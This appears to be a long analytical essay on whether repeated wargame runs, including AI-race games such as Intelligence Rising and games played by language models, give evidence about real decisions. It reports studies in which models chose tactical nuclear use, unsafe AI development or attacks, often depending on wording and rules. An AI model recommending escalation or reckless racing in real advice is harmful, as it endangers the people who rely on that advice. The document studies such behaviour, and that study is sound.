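At the pace of Intelligence Rising, even 84 runs would take more than seven years. Schneider and colleagues reached 115 teams much faster by having many play at once, in 12 sessions. Twelve sessions of eight runs each would give 96 runs and need 576 players, four fewer than Schneider and colleagues had. Each session should include four runs of each version, with groups assigned at random, so that a host who makes everyone suspicious affects both versions equally. The 12 spare runs allow for groups that leave early.

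Suppose that 34 of the 48 groups with weak inspections cheat, compared with 19 of the 48 with strong ones. The difference is 31 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 12 to 50. The organiser could say with some confidence that strong inspections reduce cheating in this game, but not by how much. If the counts were 30 and 29 instead, the interval would include a reduction of about 20 points, so it would be wrong to report that strong inspections make no difference.

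## Can language models play the missing runs?

Few organisers can recruit 576 people for one experiment, but a language model can play every role in a text-based game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expect models to play hundreds of games within hours, while people would need months to play a few dozen. An organiser can also return a game to its third turn, change one order and play on from there, whereas human players would remember the first attempt.

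Model players also leave a complete record. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play 21 nuclear crisis games and collected about 780,000 words of their reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Older programs could play the missing runs only in games with fixed moves, such as chess. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works on AI in wargames and concludes that, before language models, computers could not practically handle games in which players can propose anything and an adjudicator improvises the result. Intelligence Rising is largely a game of this kind.

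### Do models play like people?

*Human vs. Machine* compared 48 teams of national security experts with three OpenAI models in a crisis near Taiwan. A single model wrote out a whole team's discussion and then chose among 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. With only 48 human teams, though, the researchers could easily have missed moderate differences.

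The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to debate. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the team did. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

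One of its results is more encouraging. The experts' choices changed with China's behaviour, but not with the accuracy of a new AI weapon or the training of its crew. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, although they chose many individual actions at different rates from the experts. GPT-3.5's choices also changed with the crew's training.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students in four crisis simulations, using the same briefings and options for both. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. But the study seems to have had only one student group for each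 role, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did.

Experts can also judge a model's play directly. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a five-turn Arctic crisis game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO military representatives. Its moves were coherent, but specialists on Russia found them too measured. For example, it never made a nuclear threat. Some of this restraint came from the organisers' instructions, which penalised escalation.

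### What a thousand runs of one model measure

The best evidence on an AI race comes from the game in which two companies repeatedly choose between Safe and Unsafe development. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play it and compared them with 340 of the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The average across all seven models is just over 50 per cent, which looks close to human behaviour. Without the three Gemini models, the average falls to less than a third, so an organiser could get either average by choosing which models to include.

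Each model also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's 60 records all fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but about half of its records fitted none of the patterns. A model can therefore come close to the human average while playing very differently from people.

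Groups of people differ in knowledge, temperament and experience, whereas repeated runs of one model begin with the same training and instructions and differ only through chance in the wording and whatever follows from it. Suppose one model playing Intelligence Rising invaded Taiwan in 330 of 1,000 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its invasion rate would be 30 to 36 per cent, far narrower than 43 human runs could give. But it would describe how often that model invades under those instructions, and a different model might invade in nearly every run or in none. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a precise answer that is still wrong.

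An organiser could try to add variety by giving the players personalities. Newer models do respond to this. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 6 per cent of its decisions as leader when the instructions described a cautious executive, and in 63 per cent when they described a risk-taker. An equal mix of the two would give about 35 per cent, but that figure depends on the organiser's choice of mix. Getting the mix right would require knowing how cautious real players are and how each type behaves, which the human runs were supposed to reveal.

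### Where does the escalation come from?

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

The 95 per cent figure represents 20 of 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. A series with only that pairing might have made models look peaceful.

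Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of having them play a game, and found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Both studies included GPT-5.2.

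Some of the gap comes from what each study counted. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each across both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The rest could come from the game itself, which has a winner and an opponent who retaliates.

League and Dawson suspect that the players' goals matter most. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models playing them set their own aims. The states avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

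There were only a few runs of each version. The models could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne had models choose from a menu, and League and Dawson acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered. They propose running one fixed model a few hundred times, changing the goals and the menu separately. The same test would suit Intelligence Rising, which tells its teams how to win. If teams of models attacked the leader much less often without a winning condition, the scoring would seem a more likely cause of the attacks in the human runs.

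Other experiments have changed one feature at a time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports 320 games in which each player decided in every period whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent who could not retaliate. The table shows how much such changes can affect the results.

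| Source | What changed | What the study counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | A third player joined | Games with an attack | 65% | 81% |
| Chupilkin | Players knew which period was the last | Games with an attack | 65% | 100% |
| Chupilkin | Players could send public messages | Games with an attack | 65% | 42.5% |
| Payne | The scenario had a deadline | Tactical nuclear use by GPT-5.2 | 17% | 100% |
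| Jensen and colleagues | The model advised North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threats or use | 10% | 31% |
| Touchent | The model had to reason in Japanese instead of English | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 37% |

The deadline result is less certain than it looks, because Payne's scenarios with deadlines also differed from the rest in other ways. His games also had a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. That rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, so anyone who only counted endings would have attributed wars to GPT-5.2 that it had not ordered.

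Small changes in wording can matter as much as the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs when it was already winning. Adding an instruction to do all its thinking in English raised this to 93 per cent. Few organisers would expect that instruction to affect the result, and a human player would probably ignore it. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language, so a test on one of them would not have shown the effect.

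A language model can also give different answers when it replays the same position. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a new order each time. The model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### A simulated AGI race, and what models have read

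An open-source simulation from 2026 comes closest to replacing runs of Intelligence Rising. In it, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek race to AGI, each playing the company that made it. The simulation's developers report several patterns familiar from Intelligence Rising, including concentrated power, blocs along national lines and destabilising races.

The comparison is weak because each run lasted only three one-year turns, while a run of Intelligence Rising usually covers 8 to 12 years. The developers also chose the companies' starting resources and set national limits on computing power, so the concentration of power partly reflects their choices. Players can undermine a competitor's influence but can't sign treaties or launch military attacks, and they always tell the truth about their actions. The simulation therefore can't show whether agreements last, and its developers make no claims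 about long-term outcomes.

Another problem is that a jury of Claude, GPT and Gemini models supplied part of each player's score, and Claude consistently improved the most. The same jury awarded the scores for global prosperity, which were higher in runs where companies exchanged messages. The developers could check the jury's scores by giving the records to human judges who don't know which model played which company.

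Even a close match with Intelligence Rising would be hard to interpret. A preprint of the 43-run study has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it or on articles about it. A model trained on accounts of companies racing and treaties failing could repeat that pattern without responding to anything in the game. League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic wargames, where the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game.

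Models' training data also includes the theories that researchers use them to test. When Chupilkin told the models which period was the last, they reasoned backwards from it in 27 per cent of their written explanations, compared with about 1 per cent in the basic game. This backward reasoning is the standard textbook argument for attacking early. The result shows that the models can apply the theory, but it is weak evidence that governments behave that way. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the results carry over to states, and presents the games as a way to explore theories and generate hypotheses.

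League and Dawson suggest finding out when a model is reciting by starting with an exact historical situation and changing it step by step until the model departs from history. An organiser of an AI game could instead change the rules so that following a published pattern is unwise, for example by stating that any company that attacks the leader always fails and loses half its talent. If the model playing the runner-up kept attacking, it would probably be following something it had read. An older model whose training ended before the study appeared would also be a useful comparison, though it might play worse.

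### Rehearsing a human game

Models are most useful before people play. An organiser planning the experiment on treaty verification could have models rehearse the game a few hundred times to look for loopholes in the treaty. Finding a loophole once would be enough, even if the models didn't resemble people in other ways. Rehearsals could also reveal a rule that causes most of the disasters by itself, as the accident rule did in Payne's games.

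Models can also help organisers decide which variations are worth testing on people. Intelligence Rising has a limit of two actions, a fast technology tree, regular elections and an optional defection check. Giving each of these features two settings produces 16 versions, and 20 runs of each would make 320 runs. Human groups would need nearly 30 years to play that many at the pace of the original series. If governments acted too late in all 16 versions, with several different models, none of the four features would be a likely explanation on its own. If doubling the number of actions led governments to act in time, that change would be the first one worth testing with people.

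Some evidence supports using language models to play the missing runs. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 was involved in a war 96 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 32.5 per cent, but changes to the rules affected all four models in the same direction. The Safe and Unsafe race is a reason not to rely on such agreement, because the models differed in how they responded to a higher risk of a setback, while people showed no clear difference between the two higher risk levels. Human runs are still needed to confirm an effect, and screening with models could miss a rule that matters only to people.

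Language models may be better suited than people to playing the AI systems in the AI Futures exercise, since they are at least more like those systems. However, the organiser would have to repeat the runs with each new version of the model. League and Dawson argue that machine decisions are a proper subject for wargames because governments will probably rely on AI advice.

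## How well has role-play predicted real decisions?

A game can help predict real decisions only if its players decide roughly as the real parties would. Researchers can test this with conflicts that have already ended. They disguise the conflict, ask people to act it out, and compare the players' decision with the real one. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then based in New Zealand, and Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Philadelphia ran most of the experiments described here.

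Most people seem to expect little from role-play. For *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflict how often different forecasters would be right. Their median guesses were 40 per cent for students acting out the conflict and 50 per cent for experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. The students were right 62 per cent of the time and the game theorists 31 per cent.

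### One pay dispute, played 22 times

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) describes how 110 people acted out a dispute between nurses and hospital management. The real nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Negotiators from both sides helped Green with the case.

Each of the 22 groups had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Players read their own role, then the description of the dispute. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and began to negotiate. The mediators waited elsewhere, and any group without a deal after 30 minutes had to accept its mediator's help. This rule imitated a law that had just come into force when the real dispute took place. Most groups needed between 45 minutes and an hour. Each player then marked which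 decision on a printed list came closest to what the group had agreed.

Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the option that matched the real settlement, a compromise on pay. Green counted each group's decision as one forecast, so he scored the role-play as 82 per cent accurate. He also treated the most common decision as a single combined forecast, which was correct in this case.

Two of the 18 matches are weaker than the rest. The groups with real experience of negotiation, management or mediation had still not agreed after an hour and a half, so Green counted what they thought would have happened eventually. Counting these predictions hardly matters here, since the score is still 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent, if those two are not treated as matches. It would matter more in a game that often runs out of time, because the results would mix players' decisions with their guesses.

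The nurses' dispute was also the easiest case for students who only read about it. They chose the right outcome 64 per cent of the time, so acting it out added only 18 percentage points to reach 82 per cent.

### Eight conflicts

The table gives the share of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts in Green's combined results. "Chance" is the probability of picking the real decision from the list at random. The students in the "judgement" column read about the conflict without acting it out.

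| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% | 14 |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% | 10 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% | 12 |
| A telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% | 10 |
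| Steel managers disagree about buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% | 17 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% | 10 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% | 10 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% | 22 |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% | 105 |

The most common role-play decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Combining groups helps when their mistakes are spread over several options. For example, only four of the ten groups got the telephone takeover right, but no wrong answer was chosen more often. The most common decision was wrong only for the artists' protest, in which the Dutch government gave in but most groups expected something less.

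The most common result of the games matched the real decision in seven of eight conflicts. The sample for this success rate is eight, however many groups played each conflict, and Wilson's method gives a 95 per cent interval of 53 to 98 per cent. Armstrong goes further and treats the share of groups reaching a result as its probability, so that a strike in four out of five sessions means an 80 per cent chance of a strike. Eight conflicts are far too few to check whether such percentages are right.

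### What acting it out adds

People often try to predict an opponent's decisions by imagining themselves in the opponent's place, which Green and Armstrong call "role thinking". In *Role Thinking* (2011), 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, made 101 forecasts this way and were right 31 per cent of the time. Another 103 students were right 33 per cent of the time. Chance accuracy was 28 per cent, and groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. The earlier *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports that, without role thinking, 106 forecasts by experts were only slightly more accurate than 169 by novices.

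An earlier experiment, reported in *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), supports the same conclusion. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to discuss the situation from those points of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles, so the improvement seems to come from having to deal with someone who responds.

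Armstrong's longest-running case, Panalba, had no opposing side. Players acted as the board of the drug company Upjohn after American regulators had recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. Their options ranged from an immediate recall to continued sales and a legal and political fight against a ban. Over 17 years, 83 groups in 12 countries played the case. None recalled the drug, and 76 per cent chose to fight, as the real board had done. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do, without giving them a role, only 2 per cent chose to fight.

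Being on a board clearly changed what people were prepared to do. But game theorists predicted the Panalba decision correctly 84 per cent of the time in Green's 2002 study, so role-play had no advantage over them in that case. Panalba is the tested case most like a RAND exercise, where everyone advises the same side. Role-play's good record in the other conflicts therefore supports Intelligence Rising's format, which has rival teams, more than RAND's.

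The Panalba boards and the nurses also risked nothing, but the lack of real stakes may be less damaging than critics of games often claim. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 65 per cent of participants followed orders to give what they believed were severe electric shocks. According to Armstrong, a later researcher had 30 people act out the experiment, and 80 per cent obeyed fully. Psychology students asked by Milgram to predict the result had expected 1 per cent. Role-play missed the real figure by 15 percentage points, compared with 64 for the students' prediction.

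### Criticisms and replies

One objection is that researchers pick conflicts that interest them because they ended surprisingly, which would make unaided judgement look worse than it is. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied by splitting six conflicts by difficulty. Role-play avoided 48 per cent of the mistakes that unaided judges made in the three easiest and 50 per cent in the three hardest. Green found a similar pattern in his eight conflicts when he compared role-play with game theorists.

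I don't think this settles the matter, because sorting the chosen conflicts by difficulty can't show what the researchers left out. If most pay disputes end the way everyone expects, a random sample of them would leave role-play much less room to improve on common sense. There is little sign, though, that Green dropped unfavourable cases. His eight conflicts don't include a contract dispute between a journal's editors and its publisher, in which Armstrong was a negotiator. The real talks failed, as did 42 per cent of the role-plays. Adding that case would lower role-play's average accuracy only from 62 to 60 per cent.

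Other critics, including Goodwin and a group led by Erev, suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green looked at which kinds of real conflict game theorists had made predictions about in published work, and added three new cases that broadly matched, the takeover, the pay grade and the Euphrates. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26 per cent on the earlier conflicts to 39 per cent on the new ones, where role-play scored 63 per cent. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight cases, which would happen by chance about 4 times in 1,000 if the two were equally good. Green accepts that eight is still a small number and that other types of conflict might favour game theory. He also found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement more than the theory itself.

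Players also had help from the printed list of options. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the list after the conflict had ended, when they knew which outcome it had to include. A forecaster has to think of the possible outcomes first. Green acknowledges this and wants more tests on conflicts that are still unresolved. The football dispute was one such test, since Armstrong's prediction of a strike appeared in a newspaper before the strike began.

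The football case also shows how much measured accuracy depends on the wording of the options. Green's version has four: no strike, or a short, medium or long one. The real strike was long. Of the game theorists, 29 per cent predicted a long strike and 88 per cent predicted a strike of some kind. Armstrong describes three options and writes that the role-plays led to "a strike" 60 per cent of the time. If he means a strike of any length, the game theorists did better, but if he means a long strike, role-play was about twice as accurate.

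Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. The role-players' choices averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1. This is a reasonable way to give credit for near misses, but it doesn't account for options that nobody listed.

Players who recognised a case could have remembered the outcome instead of predicting it. To reduce this risk, the researchers changed names and details, and Green asked participants whether they knew the conflict. He excluded a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest. One student recognised the steel company but didn't remember its decision, and her group stayed in the results. Recognition therefore seems unlikely to explain much of role-play's accuracy.

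I worry more about how closely the researchers worked together. Armstrong supplied several of the conflicts and many of the role-play results. With the editor's permission, he also told Green that the journal would accept Green's 2002 paper if he responded reasonably to reviewers. Armstrong then wrote a favourable assessment of it. He discloses all this and points out that the design favoured the game theorists in some ways, since they were volunteers with a professional reputation to protect and could take as long as they liked. Both men invited game theorists to repeat the work, Green in his reply to critics, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002). A replication by people who hoped for the opposite result would be more useful than a study of another conflict by the same team.

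### What Intelligence Rising has got right and wrong

Intelligence Rising is old enough that some of it can be compared with real events. Its technology tree was deliberately fast, which also kept world politics recognisable during a game, and by 2024 it had proved surprisingly accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had also modelled a boom in AI products, though they didn't foresee ChatGPT specifically.

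The game's designers were less successful with the companies. They chose Microsoft as a player mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. Neglecting start-ups was another mistake. The designers also say that the firms behind openly released models and Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI are hard to model.

The game's designers made all these predictions, both right and wrong. The technology tree would have been just as accurate if nobody had ever played. Its success gives us some reason to trust the designers' judgement about technology, but no reason to think that players race, cheat or attack as real leaders would. That success is also hard to check, because Gruetzemacher and his co-authors don't say which technologies they expected by which year.

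The study only loosely compares players' behaviour with real decisions. Within a run, players' attention usually shifts from everyday harms to catastrophic risks, which the facilitators think mirrors public debate. This is weak evidence that role-play predicts real behaviour, because the technology tree puts milder applications before dangerous ones and the players had been following the same debate.

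### From a pay dispute to an AI race

The Euphrates dispute is the closest of the tested conflicts to an AI race. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq was running short of water, and both had troops on the border. Saudi Arabia brought the two governments together, and Syria agreed to release more water. Nine of the ten student groups that role-played the dispute reached the same result. This match is encouraging, but it is only one crisis, and it ended in a compromise, which students might have reached in any crisis.

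It was also a single decision at a single meeting, whereas a run of Intelligence Rising has four to six turns, each starting from the results of the one before. If a group has a 62 per cent chance of matching reality at each of five major decisions, independently, its chance of matching all five is about 9 per cent. The real chance could be higher or lower, because a group that gets the first decision wrong then faces a situation that never arose in reality. Role-play that predicts the next move well could still be poor at predicting how a race ends.

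In the tested conflicts, role-play was judged by whether the players reached the same decision as the real parties. In the appliance maker's case, three quarters of the groups correctly predicted that the supermarket chain would accept the plan, but nothing in the role-play indicated that the partnership would later go badly. Intelligence Rising also covers the consequences of players' decisions, but the facilitator and the dice largely determine them.

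Armstrong expects role-play to predict best when there are two sides, because larger conflicts are harder to reproduce. His example is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students acted out the choice of a presidential candidate. On the 12 occasions when there were also opinion polls, the convention and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times. Intelligence Rising has four teams, and a real race would involve many more companies, agencies and governments.

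Players in the tested conflicts could also draw on ordinary experience, such as knowing roughly what a pay rise is worth or how it feels to back down in an argument. Nobody has dealt with a rival who is about to deploy RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often resisted a future in which one company became rich enough to dominate everyone else. The players may have been right, or they may have rejected it because it was unfamiliar. Organisers also have nobody who can tell them whether their description of RTAI is accurate, as a nurses' negotiator could for a strike.

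Instead of using a game, a forecaster could look at similar past cases. In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), Green reports that experts who compared a conflict with others in a structured way were right 45 per cent of the time. But no race to RTAI has finished, so we have no real outcome against which to score a whole run of an AI game.

Parts of a run can be scored against real decisions, though. Each turn covers two years, so if a run played in September 2020 was also set to start then, its third turn ended in September 2026. An organiser could use the early-game narratives in the facilitators' forms to list decisions that would be on the public record, such as export controls, treaties and state takeovers of companies. Coders could then check how often the players' choices matched those of the real governments and companies.

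For new runs, the organiser could copy Green's design more closely. Before play, a second group of people similar to the players would read the same briefing and write down what they expect each government and company to do over the next two years. If the players' first-turn decisions were no more accurate than those forecasts, the organiser would have little reason to trust the later turns.

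## When is a frequency across runs evidence about the real world?

Suppose companies race in 80 per cent of a game's runs. We can treat that figure as evidence about real companies only if we have reason to think the game resembles the world in the ways that matter. People who design and study games have argued for more than sixty years about what games are useful for. Some think games mainly prepare the people who play them. Others think games can reveal what might happen, or how people respond to incentives, and a few think repeated role-play can forecast decisions.

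### An argument by internal mail

In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts about crisis games through RAND's internal mail (*Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). RAND was playing such games at the time, and Averch and Lavin were already looking for common patterns of action across three gaming experiments (*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, 1964).

Levine, the sceptic in the exchange, which he republished as *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991), worried that playing through one plausible scenario would make it feel probable, because it would become more real to the players than all the scenarios they hadn't explored. He also objected that games combine "ersatz history", scenarios far removed from present events, with "ersatz people", players who differ from the leaders they portray. He doubted that this mixture was even a good source of hypotheses. He warned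 that readers might well mistake a game result for a confirmed policy conclusion if anyone described it in words that could pass for one. Axios came close to describing a result that way when it wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

Schelling defended games on narrower grounds than prediction. He thought a game needs at least two groups that make decisions separately, without knowing each other's plans. Such groups can misread each other, bargain, bluff and threaten, which one person or one team can't do. Levine's objections have little force against this use, because a misunderstanding that nobody had imagined is worth knowing about even if it occurs in only one run out of forty. By Schelling's definition, Intelligence Rising is a game, but RAND's Robot Insurgency is not, since all its players sit on one committee and advise the same president.

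Schelling also compared a game to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew the face can't stop seeing it, so they can only find out how obvious it is by showing the picture to somebody else. Counting across runs makes sense for this purpose. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups noticed that the AI would probably have compromised their telecommunications. If only 3 groups out of 40 noticed, a government would have good reason to write the point into its plans. The players would need to know about as much as real officials do, but nobody would have to believe that a robot insurgency is likely.

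Jones answered the charge of ersatz history. He thought a game set three or four years ahead could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, because disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He didn't think this was a perfect way to plan, but he could "think of worse procedures", such as refighting the last war. His defence suits AI strategy games less well, because in those games the equipment changes most and the designers have to invent it. But it is sensible to judge a method against its alternatives, as he did, since an inaccurate method can be worth using if the others are worse. Green and Armstrong defend forecasting with role-play in the same way. Their players were wrong more than a third of the time, but people who only read about the same disputes were wrong more often.

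### What preparation assumes

Girven treats RAND's exercises as a way to measure how people make decisions, as well as a way to prepare for a crisis. Girven describes them as a growing empirical base on how people reason about AGI, and writes that they are showing how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To learn how speed affects decisions, RAND would have to vary the speed and keep the rest of the scenario the same. How often something happens in the exercises would not matter if they only let people rehearse a crisis, as Girven's phrase "not prediction but preparedness" seems to suggest. Smith and colleagues also want to use games for measurement. They write that games can help identify the strength of the relationships within a policy problem, and they want to find trends across runs to judge which policies would be best.

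Even preparation depends on the game resembling the world. According to *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (Parson, 1996), an organiser who uses a simulation to teach decision-makers about a complex problem presumes that the simulation's insights are true, important and fairly lasting. The organiser also presumes that decision-makers would act differently if they understood these insights, and that there are no stronger influences that they already understand better than the analysts do. In the Paris run of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator announced that blocking chip exports had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. If China would really respond by building its own chip factories, the players learned to worry about the wrong response.

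Parson saw more value in games as a source of creativity and insight. He considered a critical debrief essential because it lets players question how the designers posed the problem and test the lessons against their own experience, a role that participants in an experiment don't have. He also thought simulation games were unsuitable for most experiments because they are hard to repeat under controlled conditions. Smith and colleagues cite his chapter to support using games to explore poorly understood problems. The chapter supports their lists of issues and missing plans better than a search for trends.

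### Counting sunken ships

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) makes a detailed case against counting. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can point to possibilities and potential links between cause and effect, but somebody still has to judge whether they apply. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, similarly writes that gaming doesn't solve problems and that a good game increases understanding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are more ambitious, hoping to provide "valuable foresight". They cite earlier research that found games to be among the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures.

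Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled the results of many games and gave more weight to results that occurred more often. He saw some potential in the idea, but the organisation had mostly recorded the comments of senior experts. The same experts tended to attend one game after another, so a finding that appeared ten times could reflect one person's opinion.

Rubel also gives an invented example in which several warships of the same type sink in each of two games. In the first game, the umpires work out carefully whether the ships' defences would hold. In the second, they sink the ships on purpose to see how commanders handle reports of losses. Adding the two results would make the ships look vulnerable, although the second game provides no evidence about their defences. He advises combining what different games reveal about a problem without attaching significance to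 how often something happened.

This advice is too strict for a series like Intelligence Rising, whose 43 runs share a purpose and a set of core rules. Rubel himself accepts that simple games, repeated many times, have produced valid statistical data. But his other objections apply in full. He points out that players do things they would never do in reality and umpires rarely identify when this happens. He also thinks that games in which umpires decide results freely can expose flaws in a plan but can't show "who would win". That would rule out using Intelligence Rising to estimate how often China comes out ahead.

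According to Rubel, players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest when a player puts them in danger, and nobody has to plan for what happens after the game ends. All three reasons apply to AI strategy games. For instance, a team can move its whole safety staff to other work without anyone resigning. The games therefore probably exaggerate how often real companies and governments would race or attack, but nobody knows by how much.

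Some things that happen in a game are real, however. Rubel gives the example of wargames in which players exchange orders and reports over actual networks. Because the communication is real, he would let researchers treat data about it as experimental data. By the same reasoning, a player of Intelligence Rising who misreads a rival's offer has really misread it, whereas an invasion of Taiwan exists only in the facilitator's story. The frequency of misunderstandings and forgotten promises should therefore be better evidence about the real world than the frequency of invasions.

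### From the game's opening to the world

A game can at best estimate the chance of an outcome given the game's starting conditions. To get the overall chance in the real world, we also need to know how likely those conditions are and what would happen without them:

P(race) = P(race | game's conditions) × P(game's conditions) + P(race | other conditions) × P(other conditions)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose 80 per cent of runs contain a race, and the world has a 50 per cent chance of reaching conditions like those in the game. If the chance of a race under other conditions is 20 per cent, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50 per cent. If people also race 15 percentage points more often in the game than they would in real life, correcting for this lowers the 80 per cent to 65 and the overall chance to about 43 per cent.

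Only the 80 per cent figure came from the game. Someone who accepted that figure, and agreed that the game's conditions had an even chance of holding, but had no idea what would happen under other conditions, could only put the overall chance between 40 and 90 per cent.

Planners may not need to know the overall chance of an outcome. A government that wants to know what to do if it finds itself in an AI race can start from the game's conditions, however unlikely they are. But it still has to correct for differences between how events unfold in the game and how they would unfold in reality.

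### Why a thousand runs may be no better than 43

Suppose we want only the real chance of a race under the game's conditions. An estimate from the runs has two sources of error. One is luck, which matters less as the number of runs grows. The other is the gap between the game and the world, which is the same in every run. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical error, is

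variance = θ(1 − θ)/*n* + τ²

Here θ (theta) is the underlying rate of the event in the game, *n* is the number of independent runs, and τ (tau) is the typical gap between the game's rate and the real chance. With a θ of 80 per cent and a τ of 20 percentage points, 43 runs give a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 43 + 0.2², or about 0.044. The square root of that is about 0.21, so the typical error is about 21 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is still about 20 points.

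| Runs | Typical error from luck alone | With a 5-point gap | With a 10-point gap | With a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 points | 21 | 22 | 28 |
| 10 | 13 points | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| 43 | 6 points | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 5 | 10 | 20 |

If the gap is 20 points, luck and the gap contribute equally to the error after only four runs. After that, organisers would learn more about the world by making the game more realistic than by repeating it. Nobody can measure τ for an AI race, because that would take many real races to compare with the games. But luck would be the larger problem in a series of 43 runs only if the gap were smaller than about 6 points, which seems optimistic for a four-hour game with no real stakes.

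Using several games can reduce the error if their designers make different mistakes. In this example, forty runs of one game have a typical error of 21 points. Ten runs of each of four games would have a typical error of about 12 points, provided the games' gaps are unrelated and as likely to be too high as too low. A gap that all four games share, such as the lack of real stakes, would not average out.

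RAND's early history shows how much the choice of game can matter. In the 1950s, its mathematicians and social scientists played political-military simulations called the Cold War Games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. Another hundred runs in either division might have made its members more confident without reducing the difference between the two divisions.

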